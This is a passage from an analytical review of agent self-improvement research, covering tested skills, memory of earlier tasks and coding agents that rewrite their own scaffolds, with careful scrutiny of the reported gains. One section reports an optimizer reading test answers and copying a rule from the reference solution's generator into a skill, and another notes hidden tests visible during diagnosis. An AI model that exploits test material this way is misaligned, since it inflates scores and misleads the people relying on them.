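Tao and colleagues built an optimizer that writes and tests skills for SkillsBench. It is an agent running on the same model as the agent it helps. For each of the 83 tasks, the optimizer starts with a skill that contains no specific advice and has the agent attempt practice tasks. It reads the records of those attempts and writes one or two new versions of the skill, which the system scores on validation tasks. A separate reviewer rejects versions that change nothing of substance, that the agent never opens, or that don't work as written. The optimizer can create up to four versions per skill.

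The optimizer's own instructions are also a skill, and it revised them in the same way before the main experiment. One revision tightened the rule for choosing between versions with equal scores, so that a new version had to show progress on the failure it was meant to fix. All the results below come from GPT-6 Luna in the Codex scaffold.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
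| Self-generated, untested | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-writing skill | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimizer | 54.5% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with its revised instructions | 60.7% |

The full system scored 15.2 points higher than the baseline without skills, a normalized gain of 28%. Most of the improvement came from the original procedure, and revising the instructions added 4.8 points.

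Skill∞'s lead of 4.3 points over human-written skills is less solid. About three of those points come from five mathematics tasks, on which Skill∞ scored 92% and the human-written skills 40%. On the other 78 tasks the lead is a little over one point, and the human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Skill∞ still led overall by 5.3 points when Tao and colleagues changed the model, and by 3.6 points when they changed the scaffold.

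People wrote the curated skills independently of the benchmark, but the optimizer could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks. In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. The individual parts passed the automatic test, but a file that merged several of them failed its geometry check. The optimizer found the rule for grouping parts in the program that had generated the correct answers, and wrote that rule and a matching script into the skill. The agent then passed all five test attempts, having failed all five with the starting skill. How far this counts as learning a method depends on how closely the practice tasks resemble the test tasks, since a skill can fit its practice tasks and few others.

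### Why testing appears to make the difference

A model that writes a skill before attempting any task can draw only on its training and the task files. When it uses the skill later, it follows its own untested assumptions as instructions. In the 3D-scan example, the model wrote down a guess about millimetres, then treated it as fact in the next session. Checking one trial run against a correct answer would have exposed the error.

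Agents in SkillsBench had to write procedures they had never carried out, while Voyager stored programs it had already seen work. SkillsBench's poor results for self-generated skills are therefore evidence against writing skills in advance, but much weaker evidence against extracting them from experience. GRASP's untested library, which grew out of real failures, gained 23 points when the model made four proposals at a time.

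Testing adds to experience by removing edits that sound right but do harm, and by giving the model new information about which of its ideas work in this environment. GRASP provides the best evidence that testing removes harmful edits, because its versions with and without the test used the same model and practice tasks. Skill∞ is weaker evidence of this. Compared with untested self-generated skills, its optimizer had practice tasks, reference solutions and several attempts as well as validation, and Tao and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing only the validation step.

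Testing also takes a lot of compute. GRASP used 411 agent runs for testing per batch of 48 practice tasks, and Skill∞ used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, most of them text that the system had already processed. Both methods also need a reliable way to check results. GRASP used the benchmark's correct answers to sort failures and score edits, and Skill∞ used automatic tests. A deployed agent could do the same where software can check the result, such as code with a test suite. Neither experiment measured gains on work that can't be checked automatically.

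## How much do agents gain from a memory of earlier tasks?

A memory of earlier tasks can hold procedures, as a skill does, but also facts the agent came across while working, such as how a company's database stores prices or what a particular user dislikes. Some systems save whole attempts and show them to the model as examples. Others extract short lessons or routines, and still others have the model revise a single document after each task.

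### Saving whole attempts

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini a few human-written examples and had it work through practice tasks. The system saved every successful attempt and discarded the failures, because the good steps in a failed attempt are hard to separate from the bad ones. At each decision in a new task, it retrieved the passages from saved attempts that most resembled the current situation.

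| Test | Before | With saved attempts | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 73% | 89% | 59% |
| Wordcraft (combining elements into new ones) | 55% | 64% | 20% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 75% | 79% | 16% |

Without saved attempts, the agent would have needed two or three tries at each task to do as well as it did with them. On ALFWorld, the saved attempts also helped more than switching to the larger GPT-4o.

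An agent sometimes succeeds despite a bad decision, and then its attempt makes a poor example. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each saved attempt τ by how often the agent succeeded when it had τ in its input:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ · fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ), summed over the tasks i in which the scaffold retrieved τ.

Here fᵢ(τ) is the number of retrievals during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise. An attempt that the scaffold retrieved three times in a solved task and once in a failed one scores 0.75. The researchers grew several databases in parallel and kept the best-scoring attempt at each practice task. They also tried periodically replacing the worst database with a copy of the best. With this kind of selection, the agent reached 93% on ALFWorld, but practice required several times the resources.

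Five databases built by the same procedure gave noticeably different success rates on the SQL test, which is a good reason to grow more than one. Small chance differences can grow because early examples influence which tasks the agent solves next, and so which examples it adds.

### Extracting lessons and routines

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined saved attempts with written lessons. When the agent fails a practice task, it uses Reflexion and tries again. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for patterns across successes at different tasks. It can add a lesson to a list, edit one, or vote for or against one. Each lesson starts with a count of two. An edit or a vote for the lesson adds one, a vote against it subtracts one, and the system deletes the lesson when the count reaches zero. The voting gives some protection against lessons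 drawn from lucky attempts. On a new task, the agent gets one try, with the full list and the most similar past successes in its input. ExpeL outperformed its baselines in all three domains tested.

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) extracted routines that recur across web tasks, either from training examples or from the agent's own tasks as they arrived. They reported relative gains of 24.6% on Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, and 51.1% on WebArena. From a baseline of 20%, a relative gain of 51.1% would be about ten percentage points.

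The method in *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws insights from past tasks. It can also have the agent attempt one task several times so that the model can learn from the differences between attempts. The method gained 7.2 points on WebArena, but 1.5 when Ye and colleagues re-tested it.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, tested ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and two other methods on a set of questions, half of which had no valid answer, for example because they asked about something that doesn't exist. A good agent would decline to answer these or ask for clarification. Each method built its memory from 200 training questions and was then tested on 400 new ones from the same dataset. The combined score weighted accuracy on answerable questions at 0.7 and acceptable responses to unanswerable ones at 0.3.

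Across two datasets, the four methods raised this score by an average of 1.9 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and lowered it by 0.9 with Qwen3-235B. Memory raised the share of unanswerable questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 handled acceptably by 11.3 points but lowered the share of answerable ones it got right by 2.1 points, so the agent had mostly become more cautious. A fixed written hint can have much the same effect. On one dataset, a hint raised DeepSeek-V3.2's combined score from 41.6 to 49.5, more than any of the memories did, but on the other it lowered the score from 64.6 to 61.9.

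### Maintaining one document

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) and *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) both keep a single text that changes as the agent works. In ACE, the model reflects on each attempt at a task and then makes small updates to the text, which is called a playbook. This avoids the loss of detail that can happen when a whole document is rewritten repeatedly.

ACE follows the same cycle for every task. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent also revises its instructions for writing the document. The documents ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The system reached higher accuracy on its training tasks than ACE, with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

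### Daedalus: practising on self-made tasks

ExpeL and ACE learn from tasks that someone has to supply. In *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026), the system makes its own tasks. An agent called the explorer looks around the environment, proposes a task with explicit conditions for success, and completes it to show that it is possible. Another agent, the solver, then attempts the task, and a judge model checks the result against the conditions.

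When the solver fails, another model call writes advice based on the failed attempt, and the solver starts again with this advice in its input. The system accepts the advice only if the solver succeeds three times in a row. The explorer makes the task harder if the solver never fails and easier after eight failures. At the end, a model merges the accepted advice into one text, which the agent receives at the start of every test task.

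Three successes in a row are a weaker test than they seem, because each failure before the eighth gives the solver another chance at a streak. Suppose the advice has no effect and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The system still accepts advice on a task with probability

(1 − p³) × (1 − (1 − p³)⁷).

This is about 5% if p is 20%, but about 35% if p is 40%. So the rule filters out useless advice well on hard tasks, but less well on tasks the solver often passes anyway.

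Edy and colleagues compared Daedalus with earlier methods, which learned from the benchmarks' own training tasks. The comparison used AppWorld, customer service conversations from τ²-bench and business workflows from AutomationBench. The table gives average success on held-out tasks over five runs.

| Memory | AppWorld | τ²-bench | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
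| ReasoningBank | 48.0% | 64.0% | 19.1% |
| ExpeL | 59.0% | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| ACE | 60.5% | 70.5% | 26.3% |
| Daedalus | 60.2% | 67.5% | 36.0% |

Daedalus added 15.9, 10.0 and 4.3 points, which are normalized gains of 29%, 24% and 6%. It also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of AppWorld tasks solved in all five runs from 14.9% to 32.1%. The 4.3 points on AutomationBench could be noise, since the standard errors of the two scores are 3.2 and 1.5 points. ReasoningBank lost 12.6 points on AutomationBench, which is too much to be explained by variation between test runs. But Edy and colleagues built only one memory per method and benchmark, and the SQL databases show how much memories built in the same way can differ.

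These gains also include help from a stronger model. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the AppWorld tasks, while the larger GPT-5.4 proposed the practice tasks, judged the attempts and wrote the advice. With GPT-5.4-mini in every role, the gain on AppWorld was 6.9 points instead of 15.9. The other methods in the table also used a larger model to write their memories, so none of the table's figures shows how much a model gains from its own experience alone.

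Edy and colleagues built up their method in stages on AppWorld to find out which parts mattered. Advice written after exploring the apps, without attempting any set tasks, lowered the score from 44.3% to 35.7%, and spreading the exploration over 90 sessions only brought it to 38.7%. Advice drawn from the solver's attempts raised it to 54.5%, and validating that advice through repeated retries raised it to 59.0%. Most of the improvement appeared before validation was added, although Edy and colleagues credit validation as the main reason for it. The last 4.5 points are only about one and a half standard errors. The larger gain came from having the solver attempt tasks, which fits the poor results of skills that agents wrote in advance.

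The agent also scored lower when it received all the accepted advice unmerged (49.5%) than when it received the merged text (60.2%). Edy and colleagues then tried supplying five pieces of advice at every step. The agent scored 51.7% when these were chosen at random and 54.3% with the best retrieval method, which was not significantly better. Useful advice often doesn't resemble the step it applies to, so a search for similar text can miss it.

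Building the AppWorld memory cost about $110 and did not raise the cost of running the agent afterwards. Five of the 90 practice sessions were enough to get more than half of the gain.

### Continual Learning Bench: learning on the job

Daedalus builds its memory before the agent starts work, whereas Asawa and colleagues measured how much agents learn as they work. They tested agents in six domains, each with hidden structure that a model can't have learned in training but can discover over a series of problems. Two or three experts in each field checked whether the tasks were realistic and whether experience should help with them.

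The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier problems in its input, had an average normalized gain of 25.4% over five runs per domain. Readers can calculate the gain in each domain from the published totals.

| Domain | What experience can reveal | Problems | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales forecasts | Growth rates across stores and products | 12 | 71% |
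| Questions about a database | Table layout and units | 40 | 25% |
| Radio spectrum monitoring | Transmitters that are often silent | 90 | 24% |
| Bug fixes in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | 19 | 23% |
| Survival estimates for a fictional disease | Risk factors shared by five studies | 20 | 7% |
| Poker against simple programs | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 120 | 3% |

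Without the sales forecasts, the average would be 16%. In each forecasting task, the agent receives one store's sales for the past year and must forecast demand at all three stores. It loses older data unless it saves them. An agent with memory can therefore combine several of these yearly records, while an agent without memory has only one.

Some agents did worse with memory. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the standard forced bet) over 120 poker hands, compared with 317 when it started every hand afresh. In the survival task, which gives no feedback on scores, one agent dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to another study. It submitted the same estimates for all of them, although it had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies.

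Agents could also overreact to recent feedback. After one forecast, an agent concluded that it had overestimated sales of king-size beds in New York, so it predicted flat sales in its next five-year forecast. It then decided that it had underestimated sales, and forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same bed.

Asawa and colleagues also tested several systems that manage memory for the agent. The table shows the results for two models, with the cost of one run through all six domains.

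| Model | Memory | Normalized gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which shortens long histories | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short memories | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which shortens long histories | 14.6% | $27.2 |
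| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is strong for ACE, which gained less than half as much as the full history and cost over three times as much. On the spectrum task, ACE gained 0.02 points out of a possible 90. That task requires an exact list of transmitters, which ACE's playbook of lessons may not preserve. But Mem0 matched the full history's gain at the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored slightly higher than the full history, though within the margin of error.

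The error margins are also too narrow, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once. On the bug fixes, GPT-5.4 scored between 8.1 and 10.0 out of 19 without memory, depending on the scaffold and on chance. The gains from memory there ranged from −0.8 to 3.0 points, so one lucky or unlucky baseline run could change the systems' ranking.

Asawa and colleagues then split the gain into a part from retained knowledge and a part from newly acquired knowledge. Each domain is divided into stretches with different conditions. Halfway through the database questions, for example, a migration renames tables and changes columns. On the first problem of a new stretch, the agent has had no feedback under the new conditions, so any gain must come from what it retained. They attribute the gain on the remaining problems to newly acquired knowledge. The two parts, weighted by the number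 of problems, add up to the total normalized gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well. Full history and Claude Code adapted best within a stretch. ACE retained almost nothing, as did GPT-5.4 with its full history, even though GPT-5.4's input still contained every earlier problem.

This split is more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how much of a gain comes from old knowledge. Only two of the 40 database questions come first in a stretch, and one of those is the first question of the whole run, when the agent has nothing to retain. Retained knowledge can also help with later problems in a stretch, but the calculation counts that help as new learning.

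### PAST-Bench: switching the memory off

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that save notes, skills and files between sessions. It has 26 scenarios, with 204 sessions in total. The system clears the conversation after each session, so an agent can carry information forward only by saving it. In a typical scenario, the user mentions a preference in one session and later makes a request that depends on that preference without restating it. Xue and colleagues ran the later sessions with and without access to the saved material, keeping the prompts, tools and grading the same.

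All seven models improved when they ran in an agent framework called Hermes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gains ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4 (normalized gains of 28% to 49%). The gains depended heavily on what the later session required.

| What the agent must do | Average gain over seven models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact or preference | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Use a corrected fact or rule instead of the old one | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.36 |
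| Repeat a technical procedure | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Consult stored reference material at the right moment | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The gain also depended on the framework. With MiniMax-M2.7, three of the four existing frameworks gained 0.12 or 0.13, but Agent-Zero lost 0.08, mainly because its score on recalling facts fell by 0.27. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, gained the same amount overall, but nanobot's gain came mostly from sessions with corrected facts, and its logs gave weaker evidence that it had saved and read the expected material.

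Xue and colleagues used the logs to find common failures and added five fixes to Hermes. One replaces an outdated fact with the corrected one at the end of a session. The gain on corrected facts rose from 0.12 to 0.24, but it also varied more between runs. The overall gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15, an increase smaller than the variation between runs.

PAST-Bench gives clean evidence that saved material causes the improvement. It is weaker evidence of how much real users would benefit, because Xue and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that later sessions depend on earlier ones. An assistant whose users mostly make unrelated requests would gain less.

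### Where memory makes a large difference

Agents gain most from remembering information they couldn't otherwise obtain. Reasoning can't reveal a preference that the user stated last week, the sales data from a deleted file or a transmitter that is silent today. An agent without memory can often work out a technical procedure or find the right file in a codebase, so memory mainly saves it effort on those tasks. This may also explain why saved attempts helped more on ALFWorld than on SQL queries. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so an earlier success often shows almost the whole solution.

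The agent must also be able to tell whether it has drawn the right conclusion. When a query returns prices in cents, the agent knows at once which unit is used. But a poker hand reveals little about an opponent's strategy, because the result also depends on the cards. The survival task never shows the agent its score. Without clear feedback, an agent can store a wrong belief and keep acting on it.

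Finally, the memory has to preserve the details that later tasks need. A full history does this as long as it fits into the model's input. Summaries are shorter but can leave out a necessary number or name. No memory design was best in every experiment. ACE scored highest of the compared memories on τ²-bench, but it scored below the agent without memory on AutomationBench and gained almost nothing in spectrum monitoring.

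## How much do coding agents gain by rewriting their own scaffolds?

Skills and memories change what a model reads but leave its scaffold, the program around the model, as people wrote it. A coding agent can try to improve the scaffold too, because it is ordinary software like the other code the agent repairs. Reported gains range from about 3 to 42 points, and much of that spread seems to reflect how good the original scaffold was.

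### From proofs to test scores

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will raise its expected utility, or average reward. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, which showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

Such proofs are out of reach for an agent built on a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. The practical alternative is to make a change, run the new agent on a benchmark and see whether the score rises.

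Early systems used one agent to write the changes and another to do the tasks. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems, 2024), a fixed agent designs other agents, tests them and uses the results to refine its next designs. STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023) also updates the designer, based on how well its designs perform. In SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent, 2025), one agent both solves coding tasks and edits its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a rise from 17% to 53% for SICA on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, which is 43% of the possible improvement.

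SICA always builds on the best version found so far. That is efficient, but the search can get stuck when no single change improves the best agent, even if two changes together would.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine searches

Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to avoid getting stuck. Its archive lets the search return to any working version. In each round it picks a parent at random, with a probability proportional to

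1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. Even an agent at 20% keeps a small chance.

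The parent then modifies itself in response to one of its failures. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the rejected solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, with nothing specific to that project, and write it up as a feature request. The parent agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), implements the request in its own code to produce a child agent.

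This procedure gives the agent two kinds of help that a deployed agent might not have. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, so the improvements don't come from Claude alone. o1 could also see the hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure. The researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised solutions, but seeing the tests still allows a better diagnosis than knowing only that the agent failed.

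Because full testing is expensive, each child first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% and ranks among the two best agents so far attempts another 140. The search produced one child in each of 80 rounds. Of these children, 51.3% could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest.

### What the agent built and how far its score rose

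Most of the changes were sensible engineering. Besides the improved editing tool, the agent gained a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has another model call pick the best. Another change lets it take earlier attempts into account when making later ones. These workflows use more computing power per task, and Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents generally cost more to run.

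Two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A search that builds only on the current best agent would probably have abandoned both.

Zhang and colleagues measured the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of up to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks all come from three Python projects, about three quarters of them from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The same tasks guided the search, so 50.0% is not a held-out result.

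For Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) still wrote the modifications, but the agents used o3-mini to attempt the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark (16.5 points, compared with 24.0) is expected when a search picks the best of many candidates on a small set of tasks. Three separate runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search finds agents of this quality fairly reliably.

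One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so surviving agents would account for roughly $14,000 of the total. The same test on Polyglot cost $5 per agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
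| The original agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly matters. Without it, one bad modification handicaps all the later ones, and the agent gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The second row bears on whether such agents get better at making improvements, which is separate from whether they get better at programming. The SWE-bench score nearly doubled even when the original agent wrote every change. The comparison also somewhat favours the full system, because the runs without self-improvement and without the archive cost about $10,000 each, and the full system's run cost more than twice that.

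### The same models in other scaffolds

A 30-point rise is impressive only if the starting score was a fair measure of the model. Zhang and colleagues tested the starting and final agents with other models, and the results suggest that the starting score was not a fair measure. The SWE-bench columns show the agent evolved in the SWE-bench run, and the Polyglot columns show the one evolved in the Polyglot run.

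| Model | SWE-bench, start | SWE-bench, evolved | Polyglot, start | Polyglot, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On SWE-bench, all three models scored between 19% and 23% in the starting scaffold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than its predecessor. In the evolved scaffold, which limited the models less, their scores were much further apart, ranging from 33.0% to 59.5%.

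OpenHands, the human-designed agent that the evolved one roughly matched, also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It scored 53.0% on all of SWE-bench Verified and 51.0% on the 200 tasks from the Darwin experiment. The starting agent was therefore 31 points below what the same model already achieved in a public scaffold, and self-rewriting closed 30 points of that gap. The remaining point is two tasks out of 200, far less than the sampling error of about 3.5 points.

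So the whole rise on SWE-bench recovers ability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had already shown elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source agents still scored higher.

On Polyglot, the two Claude models started at 32.0% and 35.6% and gained little more than a point from the evolved scaffold. Only o3-mini, the model the search had used to test its agents, gained much, and it finished slightly below the Claude models' starting scores. The simplest explanation is that something in the starting scaffold suited o3-mini badly and the search fixed it.

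On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent scored far above Aider, a popular human-designed coding tool whose developer had tested it against this benchmark for over a year. This is the best evidence in the experiment for a gain beyond existing tools, but the comparison used the small set of tasks that had guided the search. The experiment also allowed only one attempt, whereas Aider's own leaderboard lets the agent see the test results once and try again.

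### The Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines

Two later systems kept the archive and changed how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a possible parent by its descendants as well as by its own score, because an average agent may be a good base for further changes. For each agent, it counts the successes S and failures F of the agent and all its descendants. It then draws a random number from a distribution with the average

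(1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent that solved only 2 of 5 tasks itself has an average draw of 0.74 if its whole family solved 30 of 40. The draws vary more for agents with few results, which gives new agents a chance.

Its developers reported a score of 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. As Darzi and colleagues point out, the developers used a different model from the one in the Darwin experiment, so we can't tell from the two scores which search is better.

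In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Huxley with their own system. Both started from the same agent and ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Each could attempt 200 tasks in total and make 24 modifications.

Darwin and Huxley show the model one failed attempt at a time as evidence for a modification, which makes it hard to tell a weakness of the agent from a quirk of the task. Mendel often adds a second record. The same agent's attempt at another task may reveal a recurring fault, and another agent's attempt at the same task may show what the failing agent should have done. Both records are already in the archive, so the comparison requires no extra test runs.

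| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% (+5.0) | 78.3% (+10.0) |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% (+27.1) | 93.2% (+42.4) |

The SWE-bench percentages correspond to 41, 44 and 47 solved tasks. With so few tasks, a lead of three could easily be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues say the expense kept them from running many independent searches. One passage in the paper's appendix gives Mendel's SWE-bench score as 61.7%, below the starting agent's, but the tables consistently give 78.3%.

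The Polyglot gain is far too large to be noise, and it extends beyond the 60 tasks used in the search. The evolved agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark, or 93.3%, which implies about the same success rate on the tasks not used in the search.

Several early versions of the agent failed a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. A later version solved it after learning to follow the visible tests exactly, including their function names, expected values and error messages. Mendel then used the successful attempt to improve a different branch of the archive that was still failing. If this case is typical, the model could already write most of these programs but was losing marks because its code didn't match the required form.

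The claim that the small Qwen model surpassed GPT-5 on Polyglot compares Qwen using the evolved scaffold with a public leaderboard score that GPT-5 got without it. The result shows how much a scaffold can raise scores on this benchmark, but GPT-5 might have gained from the evolved scaffold too.

Both kinds of comparison seem necessary for Mendel's lead. Without comparisons across tasks, the Polyglot score was 79.7%, and without comparisons between agents it was 74.6%, slightly below Huxley's. The model also made a difference. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in coding but is weaker at general reasoning, the same number of trials raised the SWE-bench score only from 33.3% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that working out why an agent failed takes more reasoning than writing the fix.

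Liu and colleagues did not compare their starting agent with an established scaffold running the same model. We therefore don't know how much of the 42 points on Polyglot goes beyond what Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could do in a scaffold such as Aider.

### Gains averaged over repeated runs

A single search can do well by luck, so Darzi and colleagues repeated each search twelve times. They tested the chosen agent on held-out tasks, with 100 from HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, and 145 from Polyglot. The starting scaffold was simple but suited to the tasks. It had a prompt and a loop that writes a program, runs the unit tests and tries once more if they fail.

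They compared a version of Huxley's selection rule with their own method, which tries to predict how good a modification is before running it. The method first tests 96 modifications on 16 tasks and fits a formula that estimates an agent's score from its parent's score and the text of the change. In each later round, the model proposes eight modifications and the system tests only the one with the highest estimate. Both methods used the same number of test runs.

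| Model and benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best of the 96 early changes | Huxley's rule | Prediction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Huxley's rule gained 3.7 to 6.6 points, and the prediction method gained 4.3 to 7.8. The difference between them is small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Picking the best early modification, which takes no long search, gave between two fifths and two thirds of the gain from Huxley's rule.

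These gains are much smaller than the 27 points that Huxley added on Polyglot in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and starting scaffolds, and either could be the reason. A scaffold that already runs the tests and retries leaves fewer easy improvements to find. A lack of room for improvement can't explain the smaller gains, because GPT-4o still failed almost three quarters of the Polyglot tasks after the search. Too little testing can't explain them either, because each run here used over 8,000 task attempts, compared with 200 in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

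### Where rewriting the scaffold stops helping

Starting conditions also affect the gain outside programming. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview rewrote its own scaffold for text-based games. Its progress through the game rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, 33.0 on Crafter, 25.0 on TextWorld and 15.0 on MiniHack. It gained nothing on NLE, a much harder environment.

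The model played with its reasoning mode off but rewrote the scaffold with it on. Zhou did this to keep reasoning during play from inflating the gains. But the rewritten scaffold could then supply strategies that a reasoning model might have worked out for itself while playing. Like the Darwin experiment, this one measures gains from a deliberately restricted baseline.

The failure on NLE shows two limits. A scaffold can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task, and when every version of the agent makes almost no progress, the scores provide little information to guide the search.

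### Starting from a scaffold that already works

Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding baseline. It extends mini-SWE-agent, a widely used public agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is a command line. Live-SWE-agent keeps the same control loop but adds instructions for writing custom tools and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent makes its tools while working on a problem, so it needs no separate search or two-week run.

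Some of these tools are general. For example, sed, the standard command for replacing text in a file, reports success even when it can't find the text, so an agent may believe it has fixed a bug when the file is unchanged. The agent wrote an editing tool that prints a warning when this happens. It also wrote tools for single problems. While working on a bug in software for libraries, it wrote a program to display files in MARC, a format for catalogue records that can't be read as plain text.

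The table compares the two agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% ($0.04) | 63.0% ($0.05) | 3.2 points | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) | 3.4 points | 10% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) | 4.8 points | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) | 3.2 points | 12% |

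Any one of these gains could be due to chance, because each score has a sampling error of about two points. Xia and colleagues also took the baseline scores from published results instead of rerunning mini-SWE-agent. Still, all four models improved by similar amounts, so a small real benefit is likely.

Xia and colleagues also present Live-SWE-agent as better than systems that rewrite themselves in advance. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, it scored 65.0%, compared with 56.7% for Huxley, 53.3% for Darwin and 50.0% for SICA. But Live-SWE-agent ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while the other scores come from earlier experiments with weaker models. On the full benchmark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 70.6% in plain mini-SWE-agent, without being asked to make tools. The stronger model could therefore account for the whole lead.

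The four gains over mini-SWE-agent average 3.7 points, about an eighth of the rise in the Darwin experiment. Higher starting scores explain only part of this difference, because Live-SWE-agent also removed a smaller share of its baseline's failures, between 8% and 16%, compared with 37.5% for the Darwin agent. The Darwin agent started from a scaffold that wasted much of its model's ability.

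## Do self-rewriting agents get better at improving themselves?

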